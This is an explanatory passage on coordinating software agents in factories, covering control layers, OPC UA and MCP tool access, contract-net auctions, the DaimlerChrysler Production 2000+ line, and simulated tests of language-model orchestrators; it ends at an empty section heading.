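# Multi-agent orchestration in factories and the routing of tasks by trust

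## How a factory is controlled and what an industrial agent is

Multi-agent orchestration in a factory is the coordination of several software agents that plan work, call machine functions and hand tasks to one another. A coordinating layer, the orchestrator, splits the work into tasks, assigns each task to an agent and tracks its progress. One way to assign tasks is routing by trust, in which the orchestrator weighs how reliably each agent has done that kind of work before, and sets the agent's permissions and the checks on it accordingly. Most of this is still laboratory work. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents that use large language models or similar systems and judged only eight to be near operational use, though companies have reasons not to publish what already works for them.

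### From the motor to the order book

Any agent that enters a factory joins a good deal of older software, and that software comes in layers.

The lowest level of factory control is the physical process, where sensors measure position, temperature or force, and motors and valves move things. The controller sits above these devices. It is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that drives a machine in real time. It reads the sensors, works through its program, sets the outputs and starts again, many times a second. If a clamp has to close before a spindle turns, the controller enforces that order.

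The supervisory system, which engineers often call SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), covers a whole machine or line. Operators use its screen to watch readings, receive alarms and enter commands. The production management system above it, typically a manufacturing execution system (MES), releases jobs to machines, tracks material and records quality results. The business system at the top, or enterprise resource planning (ERP), sets the basic production schedule, material use, shipping and stock levels, according to the trade publication Control Global.

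Each layer plans further ahead than the one below it, and "real time" means something different at each one. According to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary*, real time for a controller means a response within a fraction of a second. For production management it means information a few seconds after something happens on the shop floor, and for the business system it can mean a few hours after the end of a shift.

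Engineers often refer to these layers by number, which causes confusion because published versions number them differently. The two common schemes are the Purdue model and the international standard ISA-95, which ISA, the society behind the standard, describes as based on the Purdue model. The Purdue table in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, has PLCs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2. The OPC Foundation has them at levels 2 and 3. "The agent works at level 2" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which table the writer used, so it is safer to use the layers' names.

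| Layer | Purdue level in CISA | ISA-95 level in OPC Foundation | Time scale | Typical decision at a milling machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process, sensors and motors | 0 | 0 and 1 | Continuous | None: the devices measure and move |
| Controller | 1 | 2 | Fractions of a second | When to close the clamp |
| Supervisory system | 2 | 3 | Seconds to minutes | Whether a rising motor temperature needs an alarm |
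| Production management | 3 | 3 | Seconds to days | Which job runs next |
| Business system | 4 and 5 | 4 | Days to months | How many parts to make, and what steel to buy |

According to CISA, predictive models, such as those that flag a failing bearing, typically work in levels 0 to 3 of its table. Language models typically work in levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported from its control network. A language-model agent that changes the speed of a cutting tool is therefore acting far below the levels where language models typically work.

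Henkel and colleagues found that computing cost and slow response are among the limitations that researchers report most often. An agent whose model takes seconds to answer can't run a control loop that has to finish in a fraction of a second, but it can choose the machine's next action and leave the controller to carry it out. To do this, the agent needs a clear way to request actions from the machine.

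### How software reaches a machine

A milling machine from one manufacturer and a robot from another have different controllers running different programs. OPC UA gives both a common way to show other software what they measure and what they can do. The OPC Foundation, the industry body that maintains OPC UA, describes it as a platform-independent standard that covers systems from single sensors to business software. The machine, or a computer beside it, runs an OPC UA server, and other software connects to it as a client. The server presents an "address space", a structure that clients can browse. It contains variables, such as spindle temperature, and methods, which are functions that a client can call.

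The standard includes ways to authenticate the software and the user at the other end, encrypt the traffic and limit access by role. Under the specification, the people who design the system at each site decide whether to require any of these measures.

A skill is a method that performs one useful piece of machine work, such as loading, inserting or inspecting. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, give examples from a simulated factory whose modules stand around a hexagonal conveyor belt. The assembly module offers LoadUnload, which fetches a plate from the belt or returns it, and Insert, which places a wooden block on the plate. The caller of Insert specifies which magazine holds the block and where the block should go, and the module's own program handles the rest. Skills also have conditions. For example, calling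 the inspection module's Inspect skill makes sense only after LoadUnload has brought a plate inside.

Software can also bypass a machine's skills and access its variables directly. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes a language-model agent that connects to a machine's PLC through OPC UA and reads or writes its variables in response to plain language. This is more flexible than using skills but appears riskier, because the agent isn't limited to sequences that the machine's programmers worked out beforehand, and the only protection when it writes a value is whatever the controller provides.

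A language model produces text, so software has to turn that text into a method call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools to a language model. The AI company Anthropic open-sourced it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The agent's software fetches the list, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server executes the call.

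According to the official Model Context Protocol documentation, a server's list of tools may depend on the caller's permissions, so two agents that query the same server can receive different lists. The documentation also recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but a server can comply with the protocol without allowing this. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, each request stands alone and carries the name of the tool in a header. A gateway between agent and machine can therefore allow or refuse a call without reading the body of the message.

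Köhle and colleagues stack the pieces as follows. Suppose an agent needs a plate inspected:

1. The model selects Inspect from its list of tools.
2. The MCP server that belongs to the inspection module translates the selection into an OPC UA method call.
3. The module carries out the inspection (in their study, a simulation did).
4. The result travels back up, and the model receives it as input for its next choice.

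Only the MCP server holds the machine's network address and the exact form of the method. The agent works from a name, a description and a list of inputs, so the plant can replace the module behind the server without rewriting the agent.

This arrangement relies heavily on the tool's description. A description such as "load the part" doesn't specify which part, where it comes from, or what happens if the fixture is full. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, think formal models of what a machine can do are worse, because they take a lot of manual work and language models often can't use them easily. They offered the functions of a laboratory manufacturing system through MCP and had a general-purpose model plan and execute a multi-step process.

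The OPC Foundation has focused on the formal models. Its companion specifications are shared data models for particular industries and device types that give a quantity the same name and meaning on machines from different builders. In April the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert all of them, over 430, into formats that suit AI tools, including MCP. If that works, the two camps are more compatible than they seem, since an agent could call a tool through MCP and take the meaning of its inputs from the companion specification. But the announcement describes a plan and a prototype, and neither shows that agents make fewer mistakes this way.

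### What counts as an industrial agent

An industrial agent is software that observes part of a factory, chooses actions towards a goal and can request or command work from machines, people or other agents. A language-model agent is an industrial agent in which a large language model chooses the actions and calls software tools. Henkel and colleagues quote two older, similar definitions. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge describes an agent as a computer system "capable of autonomous action" in its environment, and the German engineering guideline VDI/VDE 2653 defines one as an encapsulated unit with specified objectives for controlling a technical system.

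Programmers write every branch of a fixed control program in advance, including the branches for faults. Köhle and colleagues point to a fault that this method handles badly, in which a machine function reports success but the plate it was supposed to move hasn't moved. A fixed program goes on to the next step unless a programmer anticipated this case. An agent with access to the plant's state can, at least in principle, notice that the plate isn't where it should be and choose another route itself.

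Language models are less predictable than conventional programs. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into them, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. Most factory tasks need a program that does exactly the same thing every time.

The difference between an industrial agent and an ordinary control program is one of degree, and an agent doesn't need a language model. Researchers have studied industrial agents for decades, and the conventional ones ran on rules or optimisation methods. Programmers write a rule-based agent too, but they give it a goal and a set of permitted actions, and it works out the order in which to take them as conditions change.

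Assistants that only advise are harder to separate from agents. A maintenance chatbot that explains an error code to a technician is not an agent in this sense, because nothing happens until the technician acts. Henkel and colleagues included only systems that act autonomously and excluded those that merely generate text. Helping users was still the most common purpose among the systems they included (71 of the 230 purposes recorded), and they concede that some of those systems are borderline.

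Whether a program is an assistant or an industrial agent usually depends on how the plant has connected it. A program that recommends a slower cutting speed is an assistant if the recommendation appears on a screen and an operator types in the number. The same program with the same model is an industrial agent if the recommendation arrives as a formal request that other software can approve and pass to the controller. Somebody can switch the program from assistant to agent in an afternoon, perhaps without thinking of it as a change to the control system.

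### A milling cell with four agents and an operator

The example from here on is an invented machining cell with a milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating tool, and a robot that loads blanks and removes finished parts. The two most important cutting settings are the spindle speed, which is how fast the tool turns, and the feed rate, which is how fast the tool advances through the metal. The machine and the robot expose their skills through OPC UA, and the plant runs an orchestrator at the production management layer.

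Four agents deal with this cell. Any of them could run on a language model or on conventional code. The scheduling agent and the process agent belong to the plant. The company that made the milling machine owns the builder's agent and runs it remotely. The energy agent works for the whole site and keeps the electrical load within limits. A human operator stands at the panel.

| Party | What it can read | What it may do |
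|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | Orders, due dates, whether machine and robot are free | Start jobs; call the robot's load and unload skills |
| Process agent | Spindle load, vibration, tool wear, inspection results | Propose spindle speed and feed rate |
| Builder's agent | The machine's diagnostic data, but not the plant's orders or inspection results | Propose spindle speed and feed rate |
| Energy agent | Power meters across the site | Set a limit on the machine's electrical load |
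| Operator | The panel, and the machine itself | Start, pause, change settings, accept or refuse proposals, press the emergency stop |

The emergency stop is one of the safety functions, a separate class of protection that brings the machine to a safe state independently of any agent.

The numbers in this example are invented. One afternoon, the scheduling agent has started a batch of 40 steel brackets at a feed rate of 800 millimetres per minute. The latest inspection results show rough surfaces, so the process agent proposes 700. The builder's agent has no access to those results and proposes 900, based on data from several hundred machines of the same model. A furnace elsewhere on the site is about to start, so the energy agent lowers the machine's power limit from 18 kilowatts to 14. The operator can hear the tool chattering and has one hand on the feed override.

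Each agent is working correctly, within its permissions and on the data it has. But the power a cut needs rises roughly with the amount of metal removed per minute, so the new electrical limit may rule out the faster feed. The energy agent has in effect changed cutting settings it has no permission to change, on a machine whose current job it can't see.

Two agents can choose a feed rate for these brackets, so the orchestrator needs a basis for deciding which one to ask. It must also be clear who may command the machine. The builder's agent may well be the better judge of this machine, but that doesn't give it permission to set the feed rate. If the lower power limit and a higher feed rate reach the controller within the same second, while the tool is in the metal, there must also be a rule for whether the later command wins, or the more cautious one, or the one from the party with more authority.

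## Assigning work by auction and by calculation

An orchestrator choosing which of two agents should set a feed rate faces a small case of the old problem of assigning jobs. Engineers had two ways to solve it long before language models. One program can collect all the data and calculate the best match, or the agents can bid for each job and the best bid wins.

### The assignment problem

An assignment problem consists of a list of tasks, a list of agents and a cost for each pairing. The cost can be minutes, money, energy or expected scrap. Constraints rule out some pairings. An order constraint says that one task must finish before another starts, as when the robot can't unload a bracket until the machine has milled it. A capacity constraint limits how much one agent can take on. The objective is the quantity to minimise, such as total machine time or the time at which the last job finishes.

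Let c(i, j) be the cost of giving task i to agent j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if agent j gets task i and 0 otherwise. The simplest version of the problem is to choose the x values that minimize the sum of c(i, j) · x(i, j) over all pairs, with each task going to exactly one agent and no agent getting more than one task.

Suppose the milling cell has one milling machine, A, and gains an older one, B. All the times in this example are invented.

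| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Job 2 | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |

If each machine may take only one job, there are two possible assignments. Running job 1 on A and job 2 on B takes 4 + 12 = 16 machine-minutes. Running job 1 on B and job 2 on A takes 5 + 5 = 10.

Without the one-job rule, machine A could do both jobs in 9 machine-minutes, instead of the 10 needed when the jobs are split between A and B. But B would stand idle, and the second part would be ready after 9 minutes instead of 5. A plant that is short of machine time should give A both jobs, while a plant with a truck waiting should split them. No algorithm can decide which objective matters more, so somebody has to choose it first.

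Robotics researchers also have to work out how a team of robots should divide up its tasks. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) described most of the work in their field as ad hoc and empirical.

### The contract net, message by message

The classic way to assign tasks by bidding is the contract net protocol. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) presents it as a way for networked computers to divide up a large problem, and demonstrates it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. The computer with a task to assign is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can play either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces.

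Moved to the milling cell, with the scheduling agent as manager and one agent for each machine, the exchange goes like this:

1. **Task announcement.** The manager announces a job to all agents, to a few or to just one. The message states who is eligible ("must hold a fixture for this bracket"), describes the job briefly, lists what a bid should contain, and gives a deadline.
2. **Ranking.** Each machine's agent checks whether it is eligible and ranks the job against other announcements it has received.
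3. **Bid.** An idle machine's agent picks the most attractive job and answers with the details that the manager asked for, such as machining time. It can add that it will need something, for example the cutting program.
4. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the job as soon as a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline. The award message carries the data the contractor needs to start.
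5. **Report.** The contractor sends interim reports if the manager wants them, and a final report with the result. The manager can also cancel the job, which cancels any subcontracts too.

In this scheme, a manager that gets no bids can't tell why. Smith therefore lets a manager demand an immediate answer, and an agent can reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranked the task too low. If all the agents are busy, the manager waits and tries again, but if none are eligible, it may have to relax its requirements.

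The protocol also lets a manager skip the auction if it has already identified the right agent. The manager sends that agent a directed award, which the agent may refuse with a reason. When the network is so busy that most announcements go unanswered, idle agents can instead announce that they are available.

Bids are binding in Smith's version, and an agent may have several outstanding at once, so it can win more jobs than expected and have to queue them. He considered letting agents refuse awards, but that requires extra messages. Limiting each agent to one open bid would leave machines idle while they wait for the deadline on a bid that may lose.

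### The protocol in German industry

The German engineering associations VDI and VDE adapted the contract net for factories in their guideline VDI/VDE 2193. Its second part, *Language for I4.0 components* (2020), specifies a one-step auction and an iterative one. ("I4.0" means Industry 4.0, the German label for networked manufacturing.) VDI and VDE had a more ambitious aim than Smith. They wanted components that belong to different companies to be able to form legally binding supply chains directly with one another, with no central control over how they carry out the tasks. The document therefore has a chapter on contract law, though most of its text sets out the two auction procedures.

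Otto-von-Guericke University in Germany demonstrates such a negotiation in its *Demonstrator and Testbed AAS networked*. Both the call for proposals and the proposals describe the service in technical and commercial terms, and outside partners can connect their own bidding software.

The AAS in that title stands for asset administration shell, a standard digital record of everything known about a machine or product over its life. A "proactive" shell also negotiates on the asset's behalf, which makes it roughly what this reference calls an industrial agent. The guideline specifies the messages but not how a participant decides whether to accept or reject a bid. Grunau and Wisniewski (2021), in *Analyse von Entscheidungsprozessen beim VDI/VDE 2193 Bieterverfahren*, pointed out that this decision remains a challenge for anyone who implements the guideline.

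It also isn't clear that the procedure works in a large plant. Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026), in *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*, noted that earlier studies had tried it with only a few shells, so they ran up to 512 simulated requesters against 256 providers. By their estimate, the negotiations should have taken about 30 seconds, but the largest runs took up to 360. Requesters called for proposals about four times on average before finding a free provider, up from about once in small runs, and the message load rose steeply.

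One cause may be that offers were binding. A provider that had made an offer could not make another for five seconds, even if the requester was about to choose a different provider. The experiment ran on a single virtual machine, which could take up to 90 seconds to start all the requesters, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 360. But the trend seems real. Dietrich and colleagues suggest dividing large plants into zones or having providers collect several calls before they answer.

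### Why a simple auction is short-sighted

The basic contract net awards each task without regard to later ones. Suppose the scheduling agent announces job 1 first. Machine A bids 4 minutes and machine B bids 5, so A wins. Only B is then free, so job 2 goes to B and takes 12 minutes. The total is 16 machine-minutes, when 10 was possible.

There was no mistake in either auction, but A's bid of 4 minutes did not include the time lost by making A unavailable for job 2.

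Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, report that when the aim is to minimize the distance robots travel, auctioning tasks one at a time keeps the total within a constant factor of the optimum. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) gives a factor of two for one such method, which adds a route-planning step after the auction.

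Those guarantees depend on the geometric rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct path, which doesn't apply to machining times. If job 2 took 120 minutes on the old machine instead of 12, the short-sighted auction would produce an assignment that takes 124 machine-minutes, while the best assignment would still take 10.

Some repairs take little computation. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) proposes awarding first the task with the largest "regret", meaning the gap in total cost between its best and second-best agent. In the example, job 1 has a regret of 5 − 4 = 1 and job 2 has a regret of 12 − 5 = 7. Job 2 is therefore assigned first and gets machine A, job 1 gets B, and the total cost is 10.

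Agents can also repair a bad allocation by trading tasks after the auction. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) awards one task per round and lets robots swap tasks they have already won, because bids that look good individually can be worth less in combination. In the milling cell, a swap after the bad auction would save 6 machine-minutes.

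Both repairs give up some of the simplicity that made the auction attractive. To calculate regret, the auctioneer must collect the bids for both jobs before awarding either, and with enough jobs it does much of a central solver's work.

### Product agents, resource agents and holons

Manufacturing research usually calls the two sides of these auctions product agents and resource agents. *Large Language Model-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Vogel-Heuser and Kovalenko, 2024) defines a product agent as one that makes the decisions about a product, and a resource agent as the controller of one resource, such as a robot or a machine. The product agent typically acts as manager and the resource agents bid. If a plant buys a third milling machine, it gives the machine a resource agent, which can start to bid on announced tasks without anyone rewriting the scheduler.

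Holonic designs keep these local negotiations and add a central adviser. The writer Arthur Koestler coined the word "holon" for something that is complete in itself and also part of a larger whole, as the milling cell is part of a production line. In PROSA, a holonic design that researchers at KU Leuven published in 1998, product holons hold the recipe for a part, order holons manage each job from start to finish, and resource holons represent the machines. Staff holons can advise these three, for instance by passing on a schedule from a central solver, but don't make the decisions for them.

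A staff holon in the milling cell might advise keeping machine A free for job 2. Job 1 would then go to B, which would take one extra minute. If B broke down, the order holon for job 1 could ignore the advice and request A.

ADACOR, which Paulo Leitão and Francisco Restivo published in 2006, shifts the balance between central scheduling and negotiation as conditions change. During normal production, the machines' holons follow optimised schedules from a supervisor holon. After a disturbance, they gain autonomy and negotiate directly with one another, then return to the supervisor's schedule once production has settled.

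Newer systems also mix the two approaches, sometimes by returning the decision to a central agent. In *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling of Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (2025), every machine agent calculates its own bid, and a central negotiation agent learns from experience how to score the bids and chooses the winner.

### What a central solver pays

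A central solver would have found the 10-minute assignment at once, so why would anyone run an auction?

Computation is one reason, though people tend to overstate it. For the simple problem of one task per agent, standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, even with thousands of tasks. Factory scheduling is hard because the jobs must also be put in order. Ten jobs can go through a single machine in 3,628,800 different orders, and with several machines and order constraints, nobody knows a method that finds the best schedule quickly in every case. Plants therefore use approximations. *Edge-AI-Driven Learning-to-Rank for Decentralized Task Allocation in Circular Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists heuristic scheduling and rule-based dispatch among the traditional central methods, alongside mathematical programming. The realistic comparison is therefore often between a short-sighted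 auction and a central rule of thumb.

Stale data is the more serious objection, at least on a line where machines often stop. The solver plans from the times it was given, so if machine A jams a minute later, the optimal plan sends job 2 to a machine that can't run it. The solver can recalculate, but when disturbances are frequent, another may occur before the new plan is ready. Bussmann and Schild (2000), in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, chose auctions because constantly changing conditions would invalidate an optimal schedule anyway.

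The solver is also a single point of failure, because no work is assigned if it stops. Smith claimed that no single node's failure can completely block negotiation in a contract net, and that when a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. That is true of the protocol, but an installation can reintroduce a single point of failure. Dietrich and colleagues, for example, sent their messages over MQTT, a common industrial messaging standard in which all traffic passes through a broker. If a plant has only one broker and it fails, the agents can no longer receive each other's bids.

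### An auction on a car maker's production line

In the late 1990s, DaimlerChrysler and several partners developed Production 2000+, a machining system that used negotiating agents on a real production line. At least two machines could perform each production step, and the conveyors let a workpiece bypass a busy machine or return to an earlier one.

Bussmann and Schild describe a control method in which every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent. When a workpiece leaves a machine, the workpiece's agent invites bids for the next operations. Each suitable machine replies with how many workpieces it is already handling and how many of the next operations it could do. The machine with the fewest workpieces wins, and the number of operations breaks ties.

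The count of workpieces includes those the machine has finished but that are still waiting for a next machine. Once the count reaches a limit, the machine stops accepting work. If a machine near the end of the line breaks down, the machines before it fill up and stop accepting parts, then the machines before those, until the loader at the start feeds in fewer parts. The line slows to the speed of its bottleneck without jamming the conveyors, and no central program has to locate the bottleneck.

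This rule could deadlock the line if two full machines each held a workpiece that only the other could process. Full machines therefore still bid, but attach a warning, and a workpiece with no better option can enter anyway. Bussmann and Schild proved that the resulting system can't deadlock.

In a 63-hour simulation with 36 machines, the method produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, against a theoretical maximum of 70.73. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a real version beside an existing cylinder-head line in Stuttgart, where performance tests largely confirmed the simulations. The company later moved the system to another site, added two machines and ran it for five years, until that cylinder head reached the end of its life cycle.

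These results are impressive, but they don't show that auctions beat central planning. Existing lines at the time reached at most 75% of their theoretical throughput, and the new system also had much better conveyors and machines that could stand in for one another, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the bidding. The simulated plant also suited short-sighted auctions. Its 36 machines stood in four blocks of identical machines, and if A and B take equally long for every job, it doesn't matter which one gets job 1. Bussmann and Schild also simulated a plant with one-off products and operations scattered irregularly over the machines. They called the performance satisfactory, but the case was too complex for them to calculate the optimum for comparison.

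DaimlerChrysler never installed a second Production 2000+ system because the flexible conveyors cost a lot at the start and paid off only if the products changed later. In practice, a line rarely made more than two or three major variants at once. Overhead gantries that load the machines were much less flexible but achieved similar productivity for less money, and the company used them in almost every system it installed afterwards. The extra flexibility might well be worth the cost in a workshop that makes small batches of many different parts.

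### A bid is only a claim

All of these methods rely on numbers that the agents supply. In the contract net, bidders describe themselves in their bids, and no message in the protocol verifies those descriptions. That was reasonable in the original setting, since *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines the whole activity as cooperative problem solving.

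Bussmann and Schild made the same assumption openly in DaimlerChrysler's system. They used a plain auction because a single authority designed all the agents, so the agents had little self-interest and little reason to bid untruthfully. The milling cell doesn't meet this condition because the builder's agent comes from another company, and neither do the cross-company supply chains that VDI/VDE has in mind. A legally binding bid lets the buyer sue the bidder, but the machining time in the bid can still be wrong.

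A central solver has no protection against false reports either. Suppose the agent for machine B reports that job 2 takes 3 minutes, when it takes 12. A perfect solver compares 4 + 3 = 7 with 5 + 5 = 10 and sends job 2 to B. The real total is 16, the same as the short-sighted auction produced. A planner built on a language model has the same weakness if it chooses agents by what they report about themselves.

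Economists have a partial remedy for dishonest bids, the Vickrey auction. When companies bid for a job, the lowest bidder wins but receives the price of the second-lowest bid. A bidder can't raise its payment by exaggerating its costs, so it may as well state them honestly. But this only works on bidders that respond to payment, and it only reveals what they know. It doesn't stop a supplier from promising a surface finish its machine can't produce, unless somebody measures the part and withholds payment if it falls short.

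Many false bids will probably be honest mistakes. The agent for machine B may be quoting a time that was right before the spindle wore out. In the milling cell, the builder's agent may bid 900 millimetres per minute with a good finish because it can't see the inspection results. The final report is no safeguard, since it comes from the same contractor. Köhle and colleagues give the example of a function that reports success although the plate hasn't moved. The plant needs evidence from another source, such as an inspection station or the power meter. With enough of it, the orchestrator can correct each new bid using the bidder's past record.

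## Orchestrators built on language models

An auction or a solver can only assign work already described in a fixed format, but orders often arrive as an email or a note from a planner. An orchestrator built on a language model can work out the tasks from that text. It is less clear how well it then assigns and supervises them, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### From an order to a machine call

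Suppose the milling cell receives an order that reads "40 more steel brackets, same finish as last time". (The order is invented.) A language-model orchestrator could handle it like this:

1. Software assembles a prompt from the order, the plant's current state, a list of available skills and some standing instructions that an engineer wrote earlier.
2. The model splits the order into tasks. It needs to look up last time's finish, and then the cell has to load, mill, unload and inspect each bracket.
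3. The model matches each task to a skill and to an agent that can use it. Loading goes to the scheduling agent, which may call the robot's load skill.
4. The orchestrator sends out the first task, and the agent carries it out and replies.
5. Software adds the reply to the next prompt, along with an updated picture of the plant.
6. The model chooses the next task. If the inspection found a rough surface, the model might ask the process agent for a slower feed rate before the robot loads another blank.

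The model makes a fresh choice at every turn, so the orchestrator doesn't need a separate routine for replanning. This is the method's main attraction. Choosing this way also means that one wrong reply can lead to wrong choices at every later turn.

In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) describes the chain in four levels: task, process, service and resource. The user's task becomes a process, and the model matches its steps to services that the plant's resources offer. Xia treats the model as a fairly ordinary software component. The code that turns the model's output into a structured command is a good place to catch mistakes. These are common; Henkel and colleagues counted 17 reports of agents that misuse tools or produce plans that can't run.

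Nothing in this loop calculates the best assignment, so a language model given the table of machining times for jobs 1 and 2 might miss the 10-minute split. It would be safer to give the model a solver as another tool and have it pass the times to the solver.

### Choosing a replacement machine

Replanning matters most when a machine breaks down. Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, propose a central controller that uses a language model to find a replacement. The machines' agents report figures such as throughput, utilisation and breakdowns, and the controller converts these to a common scale. The model then decides how much weight each figure deserves. The score of machine i is

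S(i) = w(1) · f(1, i) + w(2) · f(2, i) + …

where f(j, i) is the scaled value of factor j for machine i, and w(j) is the weight of that factor. The machine with the highest score takes over the work, if necessary with extended capabilities, such as a longer reach for a robot or a different spindle speed for a mill.

The weights can determine which machine is chosen. In an invented example, machine A jams, and the candidates to replace it are the old machine B and a machine C in the next cell. B scores 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for reliability, while C scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for reliability. If the model gives speed a weight of 0.7 and reliability 0.3, C is chosen, with a total of 0.78 to B's 0.55. If it swaps the weights, B is chosen, with 0.75 to C's 0.62.

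Before anything changes on the shop floor, ordinary code checks that the model's answer has the right format, that the chosen machine exists, and that the new settings fall within the machine's operating and safety limits. If a check fails, the code returns the error to the model and requests another answer, up to a fixed number of tries. These checks would catch an invented machine or an impossible spindle speed, but not a bad choice of weights, since B and C are both real machines with legal settings. Lim and Kovalenko report better throughput and machine use than existing approaches in a simulated case study.

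### Three designs in one simulated factory

Köhle and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested whether a central orchestrator is the right arrangement. They modelled their simulated factory on a real demonstration laboratory. It has a hexagonal belt and six modules: one dispenses plates, two insert wooden blocks, and the others inspect, recycle and deliver. Only one of the two modules that insert blocks can also rotate them. A typical order is a plate with five blocks in given positions.

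They built three versions of the control system:

- In the orchestrator design, a central agent runs the belt and delegates to six module agents. It sends each task over a message channel reserved for that module. The module's agent then calls its own tools until it has finished, and replies in plain text.
- In the peer-to-peer design, the six module agents send plates and messages directly to their neighbours. Each controls the stretch of belt at its own edge and has only the part of the orders that concerns it.
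- In the single-agent design, which the paper calls monolithic, one agent has the tools of every module.

All three used Gemma 4, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, which the researchers compressed to run on a single workstation graphics card. They left some randomness in its output so that repeated runs would produce different ways of recovering from problems.

Each design attempted nine challenges ten times each. The first five cover normal production, including an empty magazine that an operator has to refill and a defective block that sends the plate to recycling. Challenge 6 has two orders at once. In challenge 7, every block in the first assembly module is defective, but the second module holds good blocks of the same types. In challenge 8, the first assembly module reports that it has inserted a block when it has not. In challenge 9, one stretch of the conveyor likewise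 reports success when the plate has not moved.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: normal production | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: all blocks in one module defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: assembly module falsely reports success | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: conveyor falsely reports success | 100% | 50% | 40% |
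| Mean | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The single agent was also the fastest, at 163 seconds on average, against 279 for the orchestrator and 353 for the peer-to-peer design. Part of the peer-to-peer delay arose because several agents shared one graphics card in the test setup. Even the quickest runs were slow for machine control. The orchestrator took 71 seconds to make the 18 tool calls in challenge 1, or about four seconds per call.

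### The state feed and the tool filter

Conventional software helped the agents in all three designs in two ways. One was a tracking program that kept a live snapshot of where each plate was, which parts of the belt were occupied, which blocks were in stock and what the inspections had found. Software put this snapshot at the front of every prompt, so the model didn't have to work out a plate's position from a long history of its own commands.

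To measure the feed's effect, Köhle and colleagues ran the single agent without it. The mean solve rate fell from 93 to 88 percent, a difference of only four or five runs out of 90. The drop was larger on the conveyor fault, where the rate halved from 40 to 20 percent because the agent couldn't tell a broken belt from its own mistake about the plate's position.

The feed may have been better than a real factory could supply. The simulation sent an event to update the snapshot after each change of state, so when the belt falsely reported success, the snapshot apparently still had the plate in its true position. A physical plant would need a sensor that detects the plate independently of the belt's report. Otherwise the feed would repeat the false report to every agent.

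The other help was a tool filter, a program that used the current state to work out which skills were physically possible and removed the rest from each agent's list before the model saw it. For example, if the inspection module is empty, Inspect isn't on the list, so the model can't call it. This helps avoid errors because the model doesn't have to learn or remember the conditions for each skill.

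It's hard to say how much the filter contributed, because all three designs used it and the researchers didn't run any of them without it. It also rules out only impossible actions. In the milling cell, raising the feed rate to 900 just after the energy agent has cut the power limit is a bad idea, but a filter of this kind would allow it because the command can physically be sent. A separate request check has to determine whether a possible action is also sensible and permitted.

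### Why each design failed where it did

The orchestrator did badly on challenge 7 because it got stuck in a loop. It sent the plate to the first assembly module, inspection rejected it, and the orchestrator sent it back for another attempt with more bad blocks. The failing runs repeated this for about 1,050 seconds and used some two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) before they timed out. The two runs that succeeded needed more than 250 tool calls, although 18 would have been enough with advance knowledge of the fault.

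The single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs. At one point its reasoning included the line "maybe I should try the other assembly module". It had access to both modules' tools and all the inspection results, whereas the orchestrator had to rely on replies from separate agents, each with information about only its own module.

A simpler explanation may be that the model followed its instructions too faithfully. The researchers had specified which module handles which type of block and what to do after an inspection. Adding a sentence such as "if a module's parts fail twice, try another module" might have fixed most of the failures. In that case, the result would reflect the wording of the prompt more than the effects of central control. Henkel and colleagues list this sensitivity to wording among the limitations that researchers often report.

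The ranking reversed on the conveyor fault. The orchestrator ran the belt itself and did little else besides delegate, so it found out fairly quickly that the clockwise route wasn't working and sent the plate the other way. The single agent handled transport, assembly, inspection and delivery in one growing conversation. The contradictory reports led it into long series of retries, and it used over a million tokens on average. In the peer-to-peer design, no agent could see the whole belt. Information about the fault had to pass from one module to the next, and half the runs failed. Köhle and colleagues suggest giving the peers a shared memory or a channel that reaches all of them. They also concede that a factory built around one central belt disadvantages a decentralised design.

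### What ten simulated runs can tell a plant

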